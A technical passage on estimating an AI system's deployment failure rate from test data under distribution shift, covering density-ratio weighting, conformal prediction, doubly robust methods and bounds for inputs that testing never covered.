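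Many of these benchmarks involve shifts too large for reweighting. Under the Kullback–Leibler rule, a divergence of 20 nats requires roughly 485 million tests, even if the evaluator knows every ratio exactly. If a classifier can separate 10,000 test prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly, a better ratio estimator probably won't make the failure-rate estimate reliable.

### When a summary of the input is enough

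The two samples may differ mainly in something that has no effect on failures, such as the date at the top of each prompt. The evaluator can then leave it out and compare only a summary of each input, s(x), such as its topic and language. Weighting by the ratio of the summaries' frequencies, q(s)/p(s), estimates

Σ q(s) · E_P[f | s]

where f is the chance of failure and the sum is over all values of the summary. The true deployment failure rate is

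Σ q(s) · E_Q[f | s]

The two are equal if inputs with the same summary fail equally often on average in testing and deployment. This holds if the chance of failure depends on the input only through the summary, or if the mix of inputs with each summary value is the same in testing and deployment.

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel et al., 2022) gives an example in which weighting on a summary of the input works better than weighting on the full input. The input has two features. The first shifts moderately between testing and deployment and affects performance. The second is always between 0 and 1 in testing and between −1 and 0 in deployment, but has no effect on performance. No test input could have occurred in deployment, so every density ratio computed on both features is zero, and so is the estimate. Weighting on the first feature alone gives the right answer.

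A poor choice of summary can be just as harmful. Suppose the evaluator in the running example records only topics, and type A prompts belong to a topic that makes up 5% of test prompts. The extra type A traffic raises this topic's share to 5.95% in deployment, so its ratio is 1.19, and the ratio for all other topics is 0.99. Reweighting raises the expected estimate from 0.020% to only 0.022%, while the true rate is 0.22%. The topic ratios are correct and the effective sample size is almost the full 10,000, but the estimate is too low because the ratios don't capture the rise in type A's share within the topic, from 1% to about 18%.

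### Slices written by users

Mandoline, a system built by Chen and colleagues, bases its weights on simple yes-or-no rules, called slicing functions, that users write to describe how they think deployment differs from testing. One rule might check whether a sentence contains the word "not". Mandoline then uses a version of KLIEP to estimate the density ratios of the resulting slices. Users can also state how often they expect each rule to be wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that the error from leaving out a factor depends on how much that factor shifts between testing and deployment within the slices.

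They tested Mandoline on three main tasks, using test data with known outcomes to estimate a model's accuracy on new data:

- **Faces:** An image classifier labelled faces as male or female. Blurry images made up 1% of the test set and 30% of deployment, and the only slice was whether an image was blurry.
- **Comments:** A text classifier detected toxic comments. The mix of identity groups mentioned in the comments changed, and the slices recorded which groups each comment mentioned.
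- **Inference:** Eight models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The test data came from a single genre and the deployment data from many. The slices used the model's predicted answer and how uncertain it was.

| Error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | Faces (ResNet-50) | Comments | Inference, average | Inference, worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
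| Classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Least-squares fitting | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Good slices helped a lot on two tasks, and replacing the identity labels with keyword rules didn't make the estimate for comments worse. Some standard methods were no better than using no weights. The errors are small when the goal is to estimate accuracy, but an error of 0.12 points would be more than half of the 0.22% failure rate in the running example.

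The results also depend on the choice of slices. In a harder inference task, the test data included only 1% of the deployment dataset. With one slice, the error was 16.9 points. Adding slices reduced it to 5.9, and adding the output of an ordinary density-ratio classifier as another slice reduced it to 0.6. The researchers could measure these errors because they knew the true accuracy. An evaluator without deployment outcomes would have had several conflicting estimates and no direct way to choose between them.

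### Overconfident classifiers and reused inputs

Converting probabilities into odds magnifies errors near 100%. With samples of equal size, a probability of 95.5% gives a ratio of 21, 98% gives 49 and 99% gives 99. An error of a few percentage points can therefore more than double the ratio.

*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) avoids large ratios by dividing q by the average of p and q. The result always lies between 0 and 2, which makes it useful for finding where two distributions differ. But it equals twice the probability that a point came from q, as given by a perfect classifier trained on equal samples, so converting it to w brings back the same instability. Xu and colleagues also note that neural networks extrapolate poorly where data are scarce, and that the estimated ratio can be far too low there even for simple normal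 distributions.

Flexible models can also overfit when trained with the direct methods. The least-squares objective contains the term −2E_Q[ŵ], so a neural network can lower the objective indefinitely by assigning ever larger ratios to the deployment inputs in its training sample. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking and propose a correction. In one test by Srivastava and colleagues, the best corrected model estimated an average log ratio of 1.6 when the true value was 100.

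Evaluators commonly check whether the classifier is calibrated. Among new inputs that it gives a 95% probability of coming from deployment, about 95% should come from deployment. This check can often help evaluators correct an overconfident classifier, but a calibrated classifier can still give the wrong ratios. If the test and deployment samples are the same size, a classifier that gives every input a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated and sets every ratio to 1. In the running example, it would leave the estimate at 0.02%.

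Using the same test inputs to fit the ratios and estimate the failure rate can cause further errors. Reuse is harmless if the classifier only distinguishes type A from other prompts. For example, if the test set contains three type A prompts instead of five, and 10,000 deployment prompts contain 105, the fitted ratio is 35 instead of 21, so the three prompts still have the correct total weight of 105.

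A flexible classifier can memorise individual test inputs and give them ratios near zero. This also undermines weighted conformal prediction. Its proof requires the same weight function for calibration inputs and new inputs, but memorised calibration inputs get lower ratios than similar new inputs. Mandoline avoids the problem by using half of the labelled data to fit the ratios and the other half for the estimate. Another option is to split the data into several parts and calculate the ratios for each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that every test result is still used in the estimate.

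### Checking the weights

Evaluators can test the fitted ratios with a balance check, which compares a feature's weighted average over test inputs with its ordinary average over deployment inputs. If the ratios are right, the two averages should agree except for sampling noise. For example, if 30% of deployment prompts are in Spanish, Spanish prompts should have about 30% of the total weight in the test set. A clear mismatch shows that the ratios are wrong or the samples are too small.

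Passing is much weaker evidence, especially for features used in the fitting. Kernel mean matching is designed to match those features. The log-linear version of KLIEP matches its features exactly at its best fit, and so does least-squares fitting with no penalty on large coefficients. A useful check needs features and inputs that were not used in the fitting.

Even then, comparing averages can miss a rare kind of input. Suppose type A prompts are twice as long as the average prompt. The extra 1% of type A traffic raises the average length in deployment by about 1%. If the standard deviation of length equals its mean, the difference in average length between two samples of 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.4% of the mean, so the check would probably pass even without weights. In the earlier topic example, the weighted topic shares would match perfectly even though the estimated failure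 rate was only a tenth of the true one.

A more demanding check trains a new classifier to tell the weighted test inputs from the deployment inputs. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on new data, the ratios have missed a difference, though it may fail to find a difference that is rare. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) also recommends checking whether an ensemble of models gives stable ratios. Disagreement among the models is a sign that the ratios may be wrong, but models trained on the same five type A prompts could all make the same mistake.

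None of these checks uses deployment outcomes, so they can't show whether the chance of failure on a given input has changed, or whether a feature the evaluator left out affects failures.

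## How much harm does a wrong density ratio do, and can it be repaired?

An evaluator who uses a wrong density ratio estimates the failure rate for a different input distribution from the one in deployment. Suppose the evaluator fits a ratio ŵ on data separate from the graded tests and rescales it to average 1 over test inputs. Multiplying ŵ by the test distribution p then gives a probability distribution, Q̂, and the weighted test results estimate the failure rate under Q̂, no matter how many tests there are. For example, if ŵ is too low for Spanish prompts, Q̂ has a smaller share of Spanish prompts than deployment does.

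### The basic error bound

The failure rates under Q̂ and Q differ by E_P[(ŵ − w) · f]. Both ratios average 1, so their difference averages zero, and subtracting a constant from f changes nothing:

error = E_P[(ŵ − w) · (f − ½)]

Since f lies between 0 and 1, f − ½ is never larger than ½ in size. Therefore

|error| ≤ ½ E_P|ŵ − w|

The same bound applies to weighted conformal prediction. The method would keep the failure rate at or below α if Q̂ were the real deployment distribution, so under Q the rate is at most α plus half the average absolute error in the ratio. Lei and Candès (2020) proved this in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, while working on how to predict a patient's response to a treatment they didn't receive.

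An average error of 0.05 therefore allows the failure rate to be off by up to 2.5 percentage points. If the allowed rate is 20%, the true rate could be 22.5%, which is usually tolerable, but if the allowed rate is 0.1%, the true rate could be 2.6%, or 26 times the limit. To guarantee that the true rate is at most double an allowed rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would need an average error below 0.002, which is very hard to achieve. In a simulation by Pournaderi with only five input variables, a logistic regression of exactly the right form, fitted to 4,000 inputs from each distribution, still had an average error of 0.04.

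The bound is often loose. In the running example, an evaluator who doesn't notice the extra type A traffic sets every ratio to 1. The ratios are then off by 0.02 on average, so the bound is 1 percentage point, but the estimate is off by only 0.2 points (0.02% instead of 0.22%).

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* gives a tighter version of the bound, replacing the ½ with half the range of the failure chance across inputs. In the running example, that chance runs from 0.01% to 20%, so half the range is about 10%. Multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.2 points, which equals the actual error. The paper uses a case that also has just two groups of inputs to prove that no bound of this form can be tighter. But to use this version, the evaluator has to know the highest failure chance of any kind of input. If some rare kind might always fail, the evaluator has to go back to using ½.

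### Which errors matter

Errors in the ratio can also cancel. Suppose ŵ is 0.5 too high for Spanish prompts and 0.5 too low for equally common French ones, and the system does equally well in both languages. The weighted failure rate is still correct. Pournaderi makes this precise by averaging the ratio error over all inputs with the same nonconformity score before taking its absolute value, so only the part of the error that is correlated with the score remains.

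In the simulation, this part was tiny. The calibration set had 2,000 examples, the allowed failure rate was 10%, and the true ratio was at most 4.07. The table compares the general bound with the largest actual difference between the failure rates under Q and Q̂ across all thresholds.

| Ratio estimate | General bound | Actual difference | Largest estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 250 inputs from each distribution | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 6.2 |
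| Logistic regression, 4,000 from each | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 4.5 |
| Kernel density estimate, 1,000 from each | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 36 |

The kernel estimate was badly wrong, but its errors were mostly unrelated to the scores. It was still useless for a calibration-conditional guarantee, because the safety margin depends on the largest estimated ratio. That ratio was 36, which made the margin about 20 percentage points, twice the allowed failure rate, so the system had to return every answer.

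The actual differences are about as small as the simulation could measure, which is reassuring if the allowed rate is 10% but not if it is 0.1%. Evaluators also can't count on errors cancelling, because the ratio is often hardest to estimate for the rare inputs on which the system fails, such as type A prompts.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Pournaderi points out that an evaluator cannot detect a harmful error from the calibration results, because the calibration examples come from P whether the deployment distribution is Q or Q̂. The same examples and fitted ratio are consistent with both, so the evaluator cannot use them to tell which one the threshold suits.

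The ungraded deployment inputs carry information about Q, but a finite sample of them never determines Q exactly. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove that a useful finite-sample guarantee requires complete prior knowledge of either the density ratio or how outcomes depend on inputs. Without that knowledge, any method that always meets its coverage target must, with high probability, return infinitely large prediction sets.

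As an extreme case, suppose deployment inputs fall in a billion tiny clusters. The clusters are scattered just as test inputs are, but together they contain only one test input in a million. A sample of 1,000 deployment inputs would almost never include two from the same cluster, so it would look like a sample from P. A calibration set of 1,000 test inputs would almost never include an input from any cluster. The system could fail on every deployment input, and we couldn't tell from either sample.

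Every repair therefore adds an assumption, or gives the right failure rate only in large samples.

### Adding a model of the failure chance

Doubly robust estimation, which statisticians have used since the 1990s to estimate the average effects of treatments, combines the ratio with a second model, f̂(x), that predicts the chance of failure on each input. The evaluator averages this prediction over the ungraded deployment inputs and then corrects it using the graded tests:

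θ̂_DR = (average of f̂ over deployment inputs) + (1/n) Σ ŵ_i (Z_i − f̂(x_i))

The correction is the weighted average of the model's mistakes. If both models come from separate data, the expected estimate is E_Q[f̂] + E_P[ŵ · (f − f̂)]. The true rate is E_Q[f̂] + E_P[w · (f − f̂)], so the error is

E_P[(ŵ − w) · (f − f̂)]

The first factor is zero if the ratio is right, and the second is zero if the failure model is right. When both are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers. For example, if the ratios are off by 0.05 on average and the predicted failure chance is never off by more than 2 percentage points, the error is at most 0.1 points, compared with 2.5 for reweighting alone. However, an error of 0.1 points is still as large as an allowed failure rate of 0.1%.

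When failures are rare, the two models tend to make errors on the same inputs. In the earlier example, the evaluator who records only topics has the correct ratio and the correct failure rate in testing, 0.21%, for the topic that contains type A. But the doubly robust estimate is only 0.022%, the same as from reweighting alone, because neither model can separate type A from the rest of the topic.

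If the evaluator only partly separates type A from other inputs, the doubly robust estimate corrects only part of the error. For example, if the evaluator puts type A's ratio at 10.5 instead of 21 and its failure chance at 10% instead of 20%, reweighting alone gives a failure rate of about 0.11%, and the doubly robust estimate is about 0.17%.

The method also reduces noise only slightly, because the correction still depends on about five type A prompts. Even if both models were perfect, the standard error with 10,000 tests would be 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for plain reweighting.

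### Using the model's own confidence

Many classifiers report how confident they are in each answer, which provides a ready-made predictor of failure. Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), from Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, uses it in three steps:

1. Estimate the density ratios with a classifier.
2. Fit a curve that converts the system's confidence into a probability of each outcome, weighting the graded examples by their ratios.
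3. Apply the curve to the deployment inputs and average the resulting chances of failure.

Białek and colleagues prove that, for any measure that is an average over inputs, such as accuracy, the error is no larger than the curve's average calibration error in deployment. The curve is right if the ratios are right or, even with wrong ratios, if the chance of failure depends on the input only through the confidence score. If the confidence is the same for every input, PAPE's estimate is the same as the self-normalised importance-weighted estimate. PAPE therefore wouldn't help with type A prompts if the system were as confident on them as on all others.

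The researchers tested PAPE on US census data, using five types of model on five yes-or-no prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimation methods on data from 2016, and treated data from 2017 and 2018 as deployment data. After they dropped small datasets and models worse than guessing, 959 combinations of state, task and model remained. For each block of 2,000 deployment records, they divided the difference between estimated and true accuracy by the standard error of accuracy in a block of that size.

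Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 1.62 standard errors. The error was 1.08 with the confidence curve but no ratios, 1.04 with importance weighting and 0.97 with PAPE. Random variation between blocks would produce about 0.8 even if nothing had changed, so all three corrections removed most of the avoidable error, and PAPE was only modestly better than the other two. Its lead over importance weighting was wider, at 0.90 against 1.07, for the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms.

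Census records have few variables, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best on such data because the ratios are easier to estimate.

### Doubly robust thresholds

One of the two ways conformal prediction can use a second model is to put it into the nonconformity score, as Lei and Candès do. Their model predicts a lower and an upper limit for the outcome at each input, and the score is how far the true outcome falls outside them (negative if it falls inside). If the limits are right, they contain the outcome with probability 1 − α at every input, so the correct threshold is zero whatever the weights. If the limits are wrong but the ratios are right, the weighted threshold corrects them. Coverage is therefore approximately right if either the limits or the ratios are accurate.

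Yang and colleagues keep the score unchanged and use the second model in the calibration. For each possible threshold t, they model the chance that an input's score is above t, and use the doubly robust formula to estimate the deployment failure rate at that threshold. They then choose the threshold at which the estimate equals α. The error is again a product of the two models' errors, so flexible machine-learning models that are each only moderately accurate can give a negligible error in large samples. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and on average over calibration sets. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, use similar theory to get a large-sample version of the calibration-conditional guarantee.

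For an allowed failure rate of 0.1%, "large" means having enough graded examples with very high scores among the inputs that deployment favours, and a test set with five type A prompts has far too few.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid fitting the ratio as a separate step. Their threshold is a function of the input, h(x), and they fit it with the pinball loss, the standard loss for estimating quantiles. When h minimises this loss, no small change to it can reduce the loss further, so for every function g that h could move along,

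E_P[g · (1{s ≤ h} − (1 − α))] = 0

If g could be the density ratio w, this equation would mean that deployment coverage is exactly 1 − α. The method therefore needs a family of thresholds that includes w. Such a flexible family can overfit, so the method adds a penalty proportional to E_P[(βh − w)²], where β is a fitted constant. This penalty pulls h towards the shape of w. As in least-squares importance fitting, the evaluator can calculate the penalty, up to a constant, from the two samples without knowing w. With unlimited data, the penalty can only raise coverage. But if no threshold in the family can treat type A prompts differently from the rest, the method fails to account for them, just as a fitted ratio would.

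### Taking the worst case within limits

If the evaluator can put limits on each ratio, the most cautious approach is to assume the worst values within them. For a given threshold, the worst case gives every calibration failure its highest possible ratio, w_hi, and every success its lowest, w_lo. The estimated failure rate is then

Σ_failures w_hi / (Σ_failures w_hi + Σ_successes w_lo)

In the running example, finding five type A prompts in 10,000 tests is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from 0.016% to 0.117%. If type A's share of deployment is known to be 1.05%, its density ratio is between about 9 and 65. If one of the five type A prompts fails, along with one other prompt, the worst-case estimate of the failure rate is 0.66%. This is only three times the true rate, though it doesn't yet allow for chance in the number of failures.

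Park and colleagues combined this worst case with their rejection-sampling method. If the limits miss any true ratio with probability at most δ_w, and the usual guarantee fails with probability at most δ_C, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ_w − δ_C. To set the limits, they sorted inputs into ten equal bins by the output of a test-versus-deployment classifier, then used the counts of test and deployment inputs in each bin to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio.

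They compared the methods on nine shifts between sets of images, with an allowed failure rate of 10%. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated ratios had an average failure rate above 10% in five of the nine. The worst-case method's highest average failure rate was 7.8%. The table gives the results for four of the shifts, with the average number of returned categories in brackets.

| Deployment images | No weights | Weighted conformal | Binned ratios without limits | Worst case within limits |
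|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% (13) | 11.6% (19) | 10.5% (26) | 7.8% (40) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36) | 11.4% (165) | 10.7% (177) | 7.8% (216) |
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (6) | 9.7% (4) | 8.7% (4) | 6.7% (6) |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7% (9) | 11.1% (67) | 9.5% (16) | 6.1% (36) |

The method in the "binned" column uses the same ten bins and rejection sampling but treats each bin's ratio as exact. Its figure exceeded 10% in three of the nine shifts, so allowing for uncertainty in the ratios made a difference beyond the binning.

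The limits depend on the assumption that the densities are fairly smooth within each bin. Type A prompts violate this assumption. A bin holding a tenth of all test prompts, including every type A prompt, would have a ratio of about 1.09. With enough data, its confidence interval would be narrow, and type A's true ratio of 21 would be far outside it.

Pournaderi applies the same worst case to the ordinary weighted threshold, and the evaluator can calculate how much extra caution this adds. If the intervals' total width is a fraction r of the sum of their lower limits, the threshold is never higher than the ordinary one with the target coverage raised by 2r. With type A's ratio between 9 and 65, r is about 2.8%, so the target could in effect rise by up to 5.6 percentage points. That may be acceptable for an allowed rate of 10%, but for a rate of 0.1% the bound doesn't guarantee that the sets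 will be useful.

### A posterior over the failure rate

The method in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* produces a posterior distribution for the deployment failure rate at each threshold. To draw one failure rate, it gives every calibration example a mass equal to its density ratio times a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It adds one imaginary failure to stand for the unseen deployment input, rescales the masses to sum to 1, and adds up the masses of the failures. It repeats this thousands of times, and the developer picks the lowest threshold at which, say, 95% of the drawn failure rates are at or below α.

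If the ratios are known, the posterior describes the uncertainty from a finite calibration set, but it can't account for failures missing from the set. In the running example, with one type A failure and one other, the 95% upper limit is about 0.65%. But 37% of test sets have no type A failure. If such a set has one ordinary failure, the upper limit is about 0.05%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

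Lou and Luo measured how often the deployment failure rate exceeded its target. All the weighted methods used estimated weights. The Bayesian methods were designed so that the failure rate would exceed the target in no more than 5% of trials, whereas the ordinary weighted method controls that rate only on average.

| Experiment | Bayesian, no weights | Ordinary weighted method | Weighted Bayesian |
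|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression, 200 calibration examples | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Simulated classification, 250 examples | 100% | 43.7% | 7.9% |
| Wealth predicted from satellite images | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Clothing images, shifted towards hard cases | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

More data made the unweighted method worse. In the simulated classification task, it exceeded the target in 28% of trials with 10 calibration examples and in essentially all trials with 100 or more, because a larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. With 10 examples, the weighted method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials, so it gave no answer.

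The satellite result is the only one from a natural shift (between countries), and it covers only the easier cases. Lou and Luo excluded any split in which a classifier could separate the two sets of images too well or the effective sample size was below 5% of the actual sample size. This left 747 of the 2,600 splits.

In the clothing experiment, Lou and Luo shifted the deployment images towards those on which the model's predicted probabilities were most spread out. For the result in the table, they gave the ratio classifier the probabilities and several measures of this spread, and 6.5% of trials exceeded the target. When they gave it only the probabilities, it couldn't represent the shift, so it estimated the ratios badly and 28% of trials exceeded the target. With the true ratios, the share was 7%.

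None of the usual warning signs appeared. The poor ratios were too close to 1, so the effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the actual one and the classifier's accuracy looked unremarkable. The posterior was computed as if the ratios were correct, so it was not widened to account for their error. Lou and Luo suggest a joint posterior over the ratios and the failure rate as future work, and recommend grading some deployment cases in the meantime. In the running example, an evaluator who had measured a failure rate of 0.02% could grade 1,400 random deployment prompts. If the true rate were 0.22%, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 24% if the measured rate were right.

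## What can be said about deployment inputs that testing never covered?

The methods so far rely on overlap, the condition that every kind of deployment input had some chance of appearing in testing. Type A prompts are rare in testing but satisfy it, so an evaluator who runs enough tests will eventually learn how often the system fails on them. If some deployment inputs had no chance of appearing, more tests of the same kind will not reveal how often the system fails on those inputs. The data then give only a range for the deployment failure rate, and narrowing it takes an extra assumption or new tests that include the missing inputs.

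### Two systems with identical evidence

Suppose all the test prompts are in English, and 2% of deployment prompts are in Welsh. Two systems each fail on 0.1% of English prompts. The first never fails in Welsh and the second always does. The deployment failure rate is 98% × 0.1%, or 0.098%, for the first system and 2.098% for the second.

The evaluator has grades for English prompts and an ungraded sample of deployment prompts. This evidence looks the same for both systems, so any estimation method gives the same answer for both, however large the samples. The true failure rates differ by 2 percentage points, so that answer is wrong by at least 1 point for one of the systems.

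Assuming covariate shift doesn't help estimate the failure rate on inputs that testing never covered. Testing never produces a Welsh prompt, so there is no test failure rate for the Welsh failure rate in deployment to match. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the same point about training data. If an input never occurs in training, any label for it is consistent with covariate shift.

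### What the formulas return

The plain importance-weighted estimate adds up failures on test inputs, so Welsh prompts contribute nothing to it. English prompts have a density ratio of 0.98, and the estimate averages 0.098%, as if the system never failed in Welsh. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights and gives about 0.1%, as if the system failed equally often in both languages. Neither result shows that Welsh prompts are missing from the test. The upper confidence limits for weighted outcomes also apply only to the English part, so the evaluator has to add 2 percentage points to them.

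Weighted conformal prediction does better if it has the true ratio. The ratio of a Welsh prompt is infinite, so all of the mass goes to the point at infinity and the system returns every possible answer. That set always contains the correct answer, so coverage still holds, although the usual theorems exclude this case. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the coverage guarantee only for deployment distributions that the calibration distribution covers, and Li requires finite ratios that average exactly 1.

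An estimated ratio can remove this protection. Suppose the evaluator caps the classifier's probabilities at 99%, as Tibshirani and colleagues did, and the test and deployment samples are the same size. A Welsh prompt then gets a ratio of 99. With 10,000 calibration examples and an allowed failure rate of 5%, only ratios above about 500 lead to the full set, so Welsh users get nearly the same threshold as English users. If the system fails on every Welsh prompt, the deployment failure rate could be 6.9%. Methods with a single threshold for all inputs, such as the one Wang and Goel use, leave out the new input's weight, so they don't treat Welsh prompts differently even with the true ratio.

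### The average ratio as a check

The density ratio can reveal the gap before anyone looks at outcomes. In its average over test inputs, the p(x) terms cancel as before, which leaves the total deployment probability of the inputs that testing can produce:

E_P[w] = share of deployment that testing covers

The importance weights average 1 over the test distribution when it covers every kind of deployment input. If the average is lower, the gap is the share of deployment inputs that testing could not have covered. In the Welsh example the average is 0.98, so that share is 2%.

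Some density-ratio estimators preserve information about the share of deployment inputs that testing never covered. Suppose the evaluator trains a classifier to distinguish 10,000 test prompts, all in English, from 10,000 deployment prompts, of which 200 are in Welsh. A perfect classifier gives an English prompt odds of 9,800 to 10,000 of coming from deployment, so its estimated ratio is 0.98. The shortfall from 1 is 0.02, which matches the 2% of deployment prompts that are in Welsh.

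KLIEP hides the share of deployment inputs that testing missed, because it forces the fitted ratios to average 1 over test inputs. Every English prompt gets a ratio of 1, which in effect replaces the untested Welsh prompts with more English ones. Mandoline, which Chen and colleagues built around user-written slices, has the same constraint, and they assume that every relevant slice in deployment also occurs in testing. Rescaling any other method's ratios to average 1 hides the missing share too, so evaluators should record the average before rescaling.

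KLIEP can still give a different warning, through a ratio for Welsh prompts that keeps rising for as long as training continues. This happens if the model can recognise Welsh, because raising the ratio improves the fit to the deployment sample without affecting the average over test inputs. A penalty on large coefficients would stop the rise and remove the warning.

The average ratio does not reliably reveal small gaps. In the running example, the ratios have a variance of 0.20, so their average over 10,000 test prompts has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a missing 2% of deployment, but not a missing 0.1%. Even with exact ratios, it would take about 800,000 test prompts for a 0.1% shortfall to equal two standard errors. Yet a missing 0.1% of deployment could double a failure rate of 0.1% if all of those inputs failed.

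A low average can have other causes too. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, the ratios average 0.9 in the 99% of test sets that miss the rare input, even though overlap holds. Clipping also lowers the average, and Wang and Goel use the shortfall from 1 to estimate the clipping bias. They assume overlap. Without it, the shortfall is the clipping bias plus the uncovered share, so raising the target coverage by the shortfall allows for both, as long as the ratios for covered inputs are accurate. In the Welsh example, a 95% target would rise to 97%. The system could then fail on 3% of English prompts and every Welsh one, and its overall failure rate would still be just under 5%.

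### The worst case

Let u be the uncovered share of deployment and θ_C the failure rate on the covered part. The failure rate on uncovered inputs is somewhere between 0 and 1, so the deployment failure rate θ satisfies

(1 − u) · θ_C ≤ θ ≤ (1 − u) · θ_C + u

This is a version of Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. In the Welsh example, the range is 0.098% to 2.098%. More English tests would estimate θ_C more precisely, but the range would still be 2 percentage points wide.

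To show that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time without further assumptions, an evaluator must show that less than 0.1% of deployment is uncovered, even if the system never fails on the rest. Ungraded deployment prompts can help. If the evaluator checks 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds none of an untested kind, the uncovered share is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. This requires recognising an untested kind of prompt, which is easy if the prompt is in Welsh but much harder if it is an unfamiliar type of request in English.

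### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest assumption is a limit on how much worse the system can be on uncovered inputs. If the system fails at most ten times as often in Welsh as in English, the upper limit on its overall failure rate in deployment falls from 2.098% to 0.118%.

Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar chances of failure. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) developed this approach for a related problem, that of estimating how well a new rule for choosing actions would work from data collected under an old rule. The uncovered cases there are those in which the new rule might choose an action that the old one never chose.

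Applied to failure rates, the assumption is that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. For an uncovered input x, every covered input x′ gives an upper limit:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L · distance(x, x′)

The evaluator takes the lowest of these limits, capped at 100%, and averages the results over the uncovered deployment inputs. Subtracting the distance term instead of adding it gives a lower limit. Khan and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible under the assumption, even with unlimited data.

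The researchers tested the method on news articles that Yahoo had shown to visitors at random in 2009. Because the choice was random, they could use the data to estimate how any rule would have performed. They discarded records to imitate a rule that hid less promising articles from visitors who were unlikely to click, then used the remaining 10,086 visits to estimate click rates under four less restrictive rules. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points were not covered. With L = 1, the ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case ones. A model that extrapolated to the points without coverage overestimated the click rates. With the larger values of L, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the full random data.

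Choosing L is the weak point. If L is too small, the covered data may contradict it. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, with 10,000 samples, the fitted model was steeper than L = 2 allowed in 89% of trials, so the method gave no range. With L = 3, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of trials. But the covered data can't confirm that L is large enough, because the failure chance could change much faster among uncovered inputs.

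Khan and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from the decision. If the developer in the Welsh example can accept an overall failure rate of 0.2%, the system can fail on up to 5.1% of Welsh prompts, or 51 times the English rate. The developer then must judge whether a higher Welsh rate is plausible, which is easier than choosing L in the abstract.

Smoothness is probably a poor assumption for most language-model failures, because a one-word change can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. The limits are also loose in high-dimensional spaces, because most inputs are far apart. Estimating the limits takes a lot of data, and according to Khan and colleagues' theory, halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times as much data when there are eight input variables.

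Monotonicity is the assumption that the chance of failure never falls as some feature, such as prompt length, increases. It gives a useful upper limit only when the untested inputs are easier than the tested ones. If testing left out the shortest prompts, their chance of failure is at most that of the shortest prompts tested. If testing left out the longest prompts, their chance of failure is at least that of the longest prompts tested, but it could be as high as 100%.

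The table applies each assumption to a system with 2% of deployment uncovered and a failure rate of 0.1% on the rest.

| Assumption about uncovered inputs | Range for the deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.098% to 2.098% |
| Smooth with L = 0.5, each at distance 0.1 from a tested input that fails 0.1% of the time | 0.098% to 0.200% |
| At most ten times the covered failure rate | 0.098% to 0.118% |
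| No harder than tested inputs that fail 0.05% of the time | 0.098% to 0.099% |
| Same average failure rate as covered inputs | 0.1% |

### Impossibility theorems

Uncovered inputs can be easy to tell apart from covered ones, as Welsh prompts are from English ones, but they can also be scattered among them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use the scattered case to show how little the covariate shift assumption guarantees. Domain adaptation means training a classifier for the deployment distribution with labelled examples from another distribution. The learner also gets unlabelled deployment inputs.

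One construction places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. Test inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points and deployment inputs only on the even-numbered ones, so any interval contains nearly the same share of each. The correct answer at every odd point is 0. At the even points it is either always 0 or always 1, and both possibilities satisfy covariate shift. A classifier's deployment error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A system that always answers 0 makes no errors in testing, but its deployment failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and an evaluator can't tell which from the test results.

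Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift is not enough for learning, even if simple rules can barely tell the two input distributions apart, as in this example. It is also not enough even if some simple classifier does well on both distributions. When both of these extra conditions hold, learning is possible even without covariate shift. But an evaluator without graded deployment inputs can't check whether any simple classifier does well on both distributions, because that depends on deployment outcomes.

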